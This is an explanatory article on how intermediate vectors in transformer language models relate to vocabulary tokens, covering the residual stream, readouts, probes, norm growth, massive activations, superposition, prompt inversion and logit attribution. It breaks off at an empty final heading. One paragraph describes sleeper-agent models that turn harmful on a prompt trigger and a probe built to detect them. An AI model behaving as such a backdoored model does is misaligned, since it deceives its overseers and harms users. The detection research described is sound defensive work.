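# Intermediate vectors in transformer language models that match no vocabulary token

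## Tokens, vectors and layers in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. They appear only at the input and output. In between, the model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each layer changes these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's vector. A vector between the input and output is called an intermediate vector, hidden state or activation. It usually matches no token in the vocabulary, but it carries the results of the computation so far, so researchers who want to know how a model arrives at its output have put a lot of work into interpreting it.

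The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) calls the vocabulary side of a model the explicit space and the vector side the latent space. In these terms, a model maps text from the explicit space into the latent space, processes it there, and maps the result back to the explicit space as probabilities. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) notes that most of the computation happens in the latent space.

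Researchers usually study the decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT series, in which each position in a text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The textbook chapter *Transformers*, by Jurafsky and Martin, divides such a model into an input encoding, a stack of layers and a head that predicts the next token. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a stack of 48 layers. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers developed several of their methods for reading vectors on GPT-2.

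### From a token to a vector

The model starts by looking up the token's row in the embedding matrix, W_E. In GPT-2 XL this table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers, about 80 million in all, and training sets every one of them. GPT-2 then adds a vector p that stands for the token's place in the text, because otherwise "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" would look alike to much of the machinery that follows:

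h_0 = (row of W_E for the token) + p

GPT-2 adds position information before the first layer, so h_0 already differs from the token's embedding row. Many later models handle position inside the layers instead, and in those models h_0 is the row itself.

### What a layer adds

Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block, and each part computes a vector (an update) and adds it to what is already there:

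h_l = h_(l-1) + attention update + MLP update

Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each permitted position and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. Softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to 1, then gives a weight A_j for each position j. The head's contribution is

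W_O Σ_j A_j v_j

that is, a weighted average of the values v_j, which the matrix W_O maps back to 1,600 numbers. The attention update is the sum of these contributions over all heads.

The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Write h' for the vector after the attention update. The MLP update is

W_2 σ(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. W_1 expands the vector, in GPT-2 to four times its size, and W_2 shrinks it again. As for what the two parts do in practice, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

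These formulas leave out normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The common version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. GPT-2 normalises only the copy that goes into a block, so a block's output is x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)) and the running sum stays unnormalised until the end. *NormFormer* (2021) lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the many large models with this arrangement.

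That running sum is the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the final vector is h_0 plus 96 updates, two from each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. They saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads cancel information by writing out the negative of what they take in.

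By the middle of GPT-2 XL, 24 MLP blocks with 6,400 neurons each have added their outputs to the same 1,600-dimensional vector. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with large vectors, the rows of W_E and of the output matrix concentrate in a fairly small share of the available dimensions. That leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to one another, and this information need not resemble any token's vector.

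Newer models change the inside of the blocks. Llama 3 uses a different kind of attention and a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLP into many "experts". In both, the blocks still add their output to a residual stream.

### From the last vector to a prediction

After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's logit, its raw score. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

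p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

For example, a made-up model without normalisation could have vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with the output rows cat = (2, 0), dog = (0, 2) and seven = (−1, −1). If the last vector is (1.5, 0.5), the logits are 3, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. A program then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next position.

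Elhage and colleagues explain why W_U shouldn't simply undo W_E. A transformer with no layers goes straight from W_E to W_U, so the best it can do is predict the next token from the current one. It should therefore turn "Barack" into "Obama" rather than back into "Barack".

*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, notes that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to convert the final vectors into token scores. If a token's input vector is multiplied by this matrix, nearly all the probability goes to that token. This makes the layers' task harder, because they have to turn a vector that decodes to the current token into one that decodes to the next. The intermediate vectors need not decode to either.

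### Three senses of "not tied to a token"

Someone who says that an intermediate vector isn't tied to a token may mean any of the following.

- **No matching row.** The vector equals no row of W_E and no row of W_U.
- **No sensible readout.** A token readout, meaning a ranking of the vocabulary computed from the vector, puts no token on top that makes sense in the context.
- **No one-token name.** The vector encodes something for which the vocabulary has no single token.

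Almost no intermediate vector matches a vocabulary row, which is unsurprising because the vocabulary supplies only a finite set of points in a continuous space. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) sets this out formally. Even if each of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 coordinates could take only two values, there would be 2^1600 possible vectors, a number with 482 digits, but only 50,257 rows. Moving away from the rows is also useful, because an intermediate vector summarises a token together with its context, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it in its notation section. The token "bank" has the same row whether the sentence concerns loans or rivers. If its vector still equalled that row after the last layer, the model would have to make the same prediction in both sentences.

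A vector also doesn't have to equal a row to give a token the highest logit. Mabrok assigns each token a region, the set of vectors that give it the highest logit. In the toy model, (1.5, 0.5), (1.6, 0.5) and (40, 3) all lie in the region of "cat". The token with the highest logit is guaranteed to have the nearest row only under special conditions, such as when all rows have equal length. The vector (1.5, 0.5) matches no row, but it has a sensible readout and a single token can name what it encodes, so it is untied only in the weakest sense.

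The same is true when a real model predicts correctly. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". The last vector at the position where it made this prediction almost certainly did not equal any row of the matrix, but the right token still ranked first.

The claim that a vector has no readout is stronger, and it depends on the method of reading. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and W_U to an earlier vector as if it were the last. In nostalgebraist's trials, very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", while later ones gave wrong but sensible guesses. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top candidate was "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" only came later. Another method may still extract information from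 a vector for which the logit lens gives a nonsense ranking.

A vector's readout can also look plausible when no single token names the concept the vector represents. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. A readout that ranks whole tokens could show "photo" at best, which would fit many other words too. They also allow that the network may contain concepts with no human name, reusable units of information that match no category people have. The readout doesn't reveal either problem, because it ranks only the tokens in the vocabulary and always puts one of them first.

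### Why nothing guarantees a readable middle

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next. The penalty at each position is −log p(next token), computed from the final prediction. It has no separate term for the intermediate vectors, h_1 to h_47 in GPT-2 XL, so training shapes them only through their effect on the output. Many different sets of intermediate vectors would give the same output.

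Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (they fold normalisation into the neighbouring weights). An individual coordinate of a vector, such as the 700th, therefore has no meaning of its own. If the stream holds a piece of information in some simple form, a direction in the space is the natural candidate, and it may involve all the coordinates. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis, under which the projection of the vector onto the direction roughly measures how strongly a concept is present. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

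Rotating the whole stream would not affect a readout, because W_U would rotate with it. Nostalgebraist considers a harder case, in which each layer first rotates the vector by some arbitrary amount and later computation accounts for the rotation. Suppose a layer of the toy model rotates (1.5, 0.5) by 180 degrees, to (−1.5, −0.5), and the next layer rotates it back. The final prediction is still "cat". A readout between the two layers would give "seven" a probability of about 95%, though the vector has lost no information.

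Nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models don't do this to every vector. First, a layer computes x + f(x), so it is easier to leave the vector's coordinates as they are than to change them. Second, training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons make it more likely that vectors in the middle layers are readable, but neither guarantees it. Nostalgebraist was puzzled that the input token almost disappeared from the readouts after a single layer, since the same reasoning suggests that it should fade gradually.

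### Finding information and showing its use

Like a readout, a probe is a way to find information in a vector. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the intermediate vector h alone. A linear probe computes g(W h + b), where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a label. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from the vector.

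A probe's success in recovering a property doesn't show that the model uses that property. If the toy model's vectors had a third coordinate that held the length of the text, and every output row had a zero there, a probe could recover the length perfectly even though it made no difference to any prediction. Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A powerful enough probe may learn to compute the property itself, or fit noise. Researchers can check how much is due to the probe's own power with a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the vector.

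To show use, one has to change the vector and watch the output, which is what researchers call an intervention. One kind removes the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction w:

h_new = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number toy model, the direction (1, −1) separates "cat" from "dog". Removing it from (1.5, 0.5) leaves (1, 1), and the two tokens tie at just under 50% each, so the information in that direction affected the output. Removing the unused third coordinate leaves the probabilities unchanged. In activation patching, another kind of intervention, researchers copy all or part of a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

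A direction in a model's vectors can help detect harmful behaviour even if the model doesn't use that direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off harmful behaviour. The detector used a single direction, calculated as the average vector over one set of short dialogues minus the average over a contrasting set. In one such pair, the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Projecting new vectors onto this direction separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

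An intervention that removes a direction from a vector can leave traces of the information behind or damage other information that shares the direction, so a change in the output must be interpreted carefully. An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because the same information may be stored elsewhere in the vector or the model may reach the same answer in another way.

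## Where intermediate vectors lie in relation to token embeddings

An intermediate vector starts at or near a row of the embedding matrix, and every update moves it. Researchers track this movement by comparing the lengths and directions of many tokens' vectors from layer to layer. Most of these measurements describe the vectors as a group, so they can't be used to determine what a particular vector encodes, but they do show why the nearest token embedding is a poor guide to it.

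### Length

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm (length) of the intermediate vectors in GPT-2 XL on dozens of prompts. The norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, nearly a fivefold increase overall.

Adding vectors together produces some growth by itself. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L updates each have length 1 and point in independent random directions, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the sum has a length of about √L. A further update must also have a length of about √L to overwrite the sum. This effect is too small to explain the growth in GPT-2 XL. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that updates uncorrelated with the existing vector would produce much less growth than they saw.

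Their preferred explanation is that a block receives a normalised copy of the vector, so it has no direct information about the vector's true length and can't easily delete something by adding its exact negative. It is easier to add new information at a slightly larger scale, which makes the old information smaller by comparison. In support of this, they found that the attention blocks' weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the blocks' outputs. They say they are guessing at why a model would benefit from this. They were also surprised that the norm falls in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

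The growth varies a lot between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyses, the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the vector grows faster than the updates do, which makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 20 by only 3 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this as a flaw and proposes a design in which a layer's contribution doesn't depend on the current norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other recent designs that limit the norm, so the growth is a feature of the usual architecture and not of transformers in general.

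If a vector grows fivefold while the rows of W_E keep their original size, it ends up far from every row. Its length alone doesn't affect the token readout, because the final normalisation removes it. In the two-number toy model with normalisation added, (15, 5) would give the same probabilities as (1.5, 0.5).

### Direction

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the directions of word vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average similarity of 0. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. This property is called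 anisotropy, and Ethayarajh also found it in the language models ELMo and BERT.

A large shared component is enough to produce the high cosine similarity between GPT-2's vectors at the end of the network, even if the vectors otherwise differ. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but subtracting the shared part, (10, 0, 0), leaves two perpendicular vectors.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by using random pairs of words as a baseline. A word's vectors in different sentences were then less alike in later layers, and in GPT-2's last layer they were hardly more alike than those of random words. Within a given layer, the best single fixed vector for a word accounted on average for less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors, after the same correction. A row of W_E is also a fixed vector, so it can do no better. The vectors of words such as "the" and "of"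 varied among the most, although these words have few meanings. This suggests that most of the variation comes from the surrounding text and not from differences in dictionary sense.

### A few very large coordinates

Some vectors have one or two coordinates that are far larger than all the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a coordinate's value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, they found such values in just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence therefore had at most four massive values out of about 40,000. The largest was around 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

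When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these few values to zero in layer 2, the model's average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over other texts did no harm. The researchers concluded that the values act as constants the model needs, whatever the input.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and got mixed results. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Setting the massive activations to zero raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7 to over 18,000, but Gemma-3-12B's only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no massive activations in the 7B version of OLMo 2, and no reliable way to predict which models this would harm.

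Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this pushes the vector towards a particular direction s. One or two early MLP blocks then add approximately

λ (s · h)²

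to each affected coordinate, where h is the normalised vector and λ is a large constant for that coordinate. Because of the square, a vector that lines up with s receives an enormous update and most others receive almost none. A late block adds the opposite values and so removes the spike before the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate in the input of one MLP block, always the same one in a given model.

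When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item of Qwen3 8B in first position, 151,830 of 151,936 produced a spike. After normalisation, the spike's huge coordinates dominate the rest, so the next block receives nearly the same vector whichever token came first. This is the clearest case of an intermediate vector that no longer resembles its token. Many attention heads place a large share of their weight on this nearly constant vector, a pattern known as an attention sink.

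The spikes seem to be a by-product of design choices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7B models from scratch, and an extra normalisation of each block's output reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without making predictions worse. Changing the attention layers moves the spikes. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. To save computation, these models use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. The large values peak just before those layers.

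Spikes can distort any average over positions. For example, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models' effective depth with a reference value. Leaving out the special token at the start of the text raised the gap between the two from 24% to 41% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Drift between layers

Even without the outliers, a direction that varies a lot in one layer may hardly vary in another. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this with covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies across tokens and how each pair of coordinates varies together. They compared the matrices A and B of two layers by

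⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Suppose vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 9 and 1 in an early layer and 1 and 9 in a later one. The score is then (9 + 9)/82, or about 0.22. If the variances had merely grown from 9 and 1 to 900 and 100, the score would be 1, so growth in length doesn't count as drift.

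In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison of covariances between layers. When Belrose and colleagues removed these coordinates, the similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart. The last layer often differed sharply from those before it, which is one reason applying the output matrix to earlier vectors can go wrong.

Belrose and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer to predict the model's output from that layer's vectors, then tried each map on the other layers. The maps tended to lose more accuracy when the covariances of the two layers' vectors were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). They still usually worked quite well on neighbouring layers, as one would expect if the vectors change gradually.

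### How many dimensions the vectors use

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent ways in which they vary. For vectors with 1,600 coordinates, it can be less than 1,600. Points along a curved wire in a room, for example, have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number is enough to specify a position on the wire. Intrinsic dimension can be estimated by counting the neighbours within a given radius of a typical point. If doubling the radius multiplies the count by about eight, the dimension is about three, since 2³ = 8.

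Valeriani and colleagues (2023), in *The Geometry of Hidden Representations of Large Transformer Models*, studied models of proteins and images and found that the intrinsic dimension of the intermediate vectors rises in the early layers and then falls. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar peak in the early-to-middle layers of five language models. They interpret the peak as the stage at which a model first forms a full linguistic representation of its input. Their stronger evidence is that vectors from this stage are the first to be useful for other language tasks. The peak alone would be weak evidence, because random noise also has a high intrinsic dimension.

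Intrinsic dimension describes how the whole cloud varies, not how many pieces of information the model can represent. A 1,600-dimensional space can hold only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses, a model uses more directions than it has dimensions, and each vector is a sum of only a few of them. These directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

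For example, four directions fit into three dimensions as follows:

- French = (1, 1, 1)
- animal = (1, −1, −1)
- plural = (−1, 1, −1)
- question = (−1, −1, 1)

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with these names and vectors. A model processing the French word for a horse might hold French + animal = (2, 0, 0). The dot product of this vector with "French" and with "animal" is 2, and with each of the others it is −2, so a later layer can easily detect which two are present. But the vector is about 1.7 away from its nearest tokens, the same distance as the zero vector is from them. Someone who looked only for the nearest token would find two equally poor matches, although both parts of the sum are meaningful.

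Adding "plural" gives (1, 1, −1), which still has a positive dot product with the directions of all three concepts present. Then adding "question" gives (0, 0, 0), which loses all the information. This is why the hypothesis requires each vector to be a sum of only a few directions. In a real model, "few" could still be dozens. A sum of 25 perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with each of them. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders to split real vectors into such parts.

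### Whether the input survives

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a model almost never loses the original text, even though its vectors lie so far from their tokens. They prove that, with probability 1, the map from prompts to vectors at the last position of the final layer is injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different vectors.

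The proof requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights have probability zero of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give the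 prompts different last vectors, and gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of weights onto the measure-zero set. Weights chosen by hand can still give two prompts the same last vector, most simply by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. The closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 apart in the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the vectors' coordinates to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deep layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also became harder to separate as the context grew.

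*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective in the strict sense, because normalisation, attention and the linear maps in MLP blocks can all send different inputs to the same output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the strict sense allows any vectors as inputs, while Nikolaou and colleagues consider only sequences of real tokens, a finite set of points in the space of possible inputs.

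Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt using the model itself and the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would also identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work.

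SIPIT recovers text by running guesses through the model and checking whether they produce the same vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also had to search in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer vectors, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidates. Most of the initial failures therefore occurred because the search considered too few candidates, not because the vectors were ambiguous.

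Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude from their theorem that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the cause can't be missing information. But the theorem applies equally to an untrained model with random weights. It guarantees that the input can be recovered, not that it is easy to read. A linear probe, or the next layer of the model, has to get what it needs from the vector in one step, without trying thousands of prompts.

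## How a layer's update changes the next-token candidates

The output matrix computes each token's logit as a single dot product between the last vector and that token's output row, so information in the vector affects the logit only to the extent that it lies along that row. Because the last vector is a sum of updates, the logit is the sum of each update's dot product with the row, and researchers can calculate how much each update added to the logit of any token.

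### Splitting a logit into contributions

Call GPT-2 XL's 96 updates u_1 to u_96. Without normalisation, the logit of a token with output row w would be

w · h_L = w · h_0 + w · u_1 + … + w · u_96

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write each logit as a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each attention and MLP block.

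Normalisation complicates the calculation because it divides the last vector by its standard deviation, s, which depends on all the updates together. Researchers usually run the model, record s and treat it as a constant. The other parts of normalisation are linear apart from a constant shift, so researchers can fold them into the output matrix. Each update then adds (w · u)/s to the token's logit. This calculation is called direct logit attribution.

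Suppose a small model without normalisation has processed "The capital of France is". Its output rows are "Paris" = (2, 1), "London" = (1, 2) and "the" = (−1, 0). A late layer receives the vector (0, 1) and adds the update (2, 0).

| | Paris | London | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Added by the update | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Logit after | 5 | 4 | −2 |
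| Probability after | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |

The update makes Paris the top candidate, although neither (0, 1) nor (2, 0) is a token's row. The new vector, (2, 1), happens to equal the row for Paris, but Paris could rank first without an exact match.

London's logit went up by 2, yet its probability fell from 67% to 27%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and Paris's logit rose by 2 more than London's, which multiplied the odds of Paris over London by e², or about 7.4. An update that added 100 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. Measuring how much each update contributes to the difference between two tokens' logits is therefore often more informative. Ferrando and colleagues do this for the text "A report about the Impressionists", after which GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1.

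Direct logit attribution measures only an update's direct effect through the output matrix. If an update in layer 5 causes an attention head in layer 20 to retrieve information about France, the method attributes the effect on the "Paris" logit to the head. An update can even have a dot product of zero with every row of the output matrix and still be necessary for the prediction.

### What attention brings from other positions

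An attention head averages values from several positions, so its contribution can be split further into one vector per position, A_j W_O v_j for position j. The dot product of this vector with a token's row is the amount the head added to that token's logit from position j. In the example from Ferrando and colleagues, "has" gets a higher logit than "have" mainly because of "report", the verb's subject, even though the plural "Impressionists" is right next to the verb.

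By the middle layers, the vector at "Impressionists" also contains information from "report", so a contribution from that position may not come from that word. Ferrando and colleagues estimate how much of each intermediate vector comes from each input token, then divide each position's contribution among the tokens in those proportions. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so they attribute 5 + 1 = 6 to it.

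Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which earlier word decides the next one. For GPT-2 Small, their attributions ranked the deciding word higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. Correcting for mixed vectors helped most when the deciding word was far away. When GPT-2 XL scored the ungrammatical option higher, the deciding words tended to contribute less. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a model could produce the right verb form through a process that has little to do with the rule.

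*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) applied the logit lens to individual heads on 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 Medium completes correctly. Only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many top tokens with the attention update as a whole. The heads' outputs showed no such overlap before multiplication by W_O, so they seem to use different coordinates from the residual stream until then.

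After "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The logit lens labeled one of the two largest heads "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and the other "cities". A token that scores well with both heads can beat tokens that score well with only one, so the block can promote "Tokyo" even though neither head has that label.

Some heads favour tokens other than the model's final answer. GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but Katz and Belinkov found a head in layer 10 that ranks "Mary" last in the entire vocabulary. Read on its own, the attention update that includes this head's output suggests the wrong name, with "John" as the top token and "Mary" at about 2%. After the update is added to the residual stream, which already favoured "Mary", the readout gives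 "Mary" almost 93%.

### What an MLP block adds

The MLP update is also a weighted sum. Leaving out the constant b_2, it equals

m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + m_3 v_3 + …

where m_i = σ(k_i · h' + b_i). The key k_i is a row of W_1, and the value vector v_i is the matching column of W_2 (they are separate from the keys and values in attention). Training fixes the value vectors, so only the coefficients m_i depend on the text. Without normalisation, adding m_i v_i multiplies the probability of a token with row w by exp(m_i w · v_i), before softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

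Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For 10 random keys from each layer, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that gave each key its largest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the texts mostly shared surface features, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

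Geva, Schuster and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by each value vector and checked whether the top token was the actual next word in the text that most activated its paired key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose to a peak of 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Some key-value pairs in these later layers resemble stored rules. For example, one value vector in layer 15 has "each" as its top token, and 68% of the 50 texts that most activated its key continue with "each", as in "when bees and wasps resemble each".

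A single value vector is also a poor guide to the whole update. On text from outside the training set, a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's pairs. In at least 68% of cases, the update's top token was not the top token of any value vector in the layer. The Paris example can show how this happens. Its update, (2, 0), could be the sum of two weighted value vectors:

- (1.5, 2) adds 5 to Paris, 5.5 to London and −1.5 to "the", so it favours London.
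- (0.5, −2) adds −1 to Paris, −3.5 to London and −0.5 to "the", so it favours "the".

Together they favour Paris.

When an MLP update changed the top token in the residual stream, the new top token was rarely the update's own top token. It was usually a third token, a kind of compromise between the two. Geva, Schuster and colleagues conjectured that MLP blocks might work by ruling out the current top token, which would let another take its place.

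A follow-up study by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, didn't support this. They examined the 10 largest weighted value vectors in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When an MLP update moved the eventual prediction into first place for good, these vectors added an average of 1.3 to its logit, and the largest single contribution averaged 8.5. When an update knocked the top token out of first place, they added an average of 0.1 to that token's logit. It lost its place mostly because other tokens gained more. In the last two layers, however, some contributions to the top token were strongly negative. The most extreme contributions came from 1.7% of the value vectors, which promote either very rare or very common tokens.

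Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of randomly chosen value vectors. The top tokens for one vector in the 12-layer GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In that model, 37% of the value vectors' top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The figures for whole MLP updates were lower than for value vectors, at 12% in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model, not counting patterns of function words and punctuation. The researchers think the students missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context.

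To show that value vectors affect the output as their top tokens suggest, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues picked 10 that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Belrose and colleagues instead set the coefficients of the most toxic value vectors to zero. This reduced toxicity in the small model OPT-125M but made no notable difference in four other models, including GPT-2 Medium. The effect may therefore depend on the model and on whether the edit strengthens benign vectors or removes toxic ones.

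Researchers still use value vectors as units of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum and, as its title indicates, rates these vectors as nearly as interpretable as the features that trained sparse autoencoders find.

### Updates that change only the confidence

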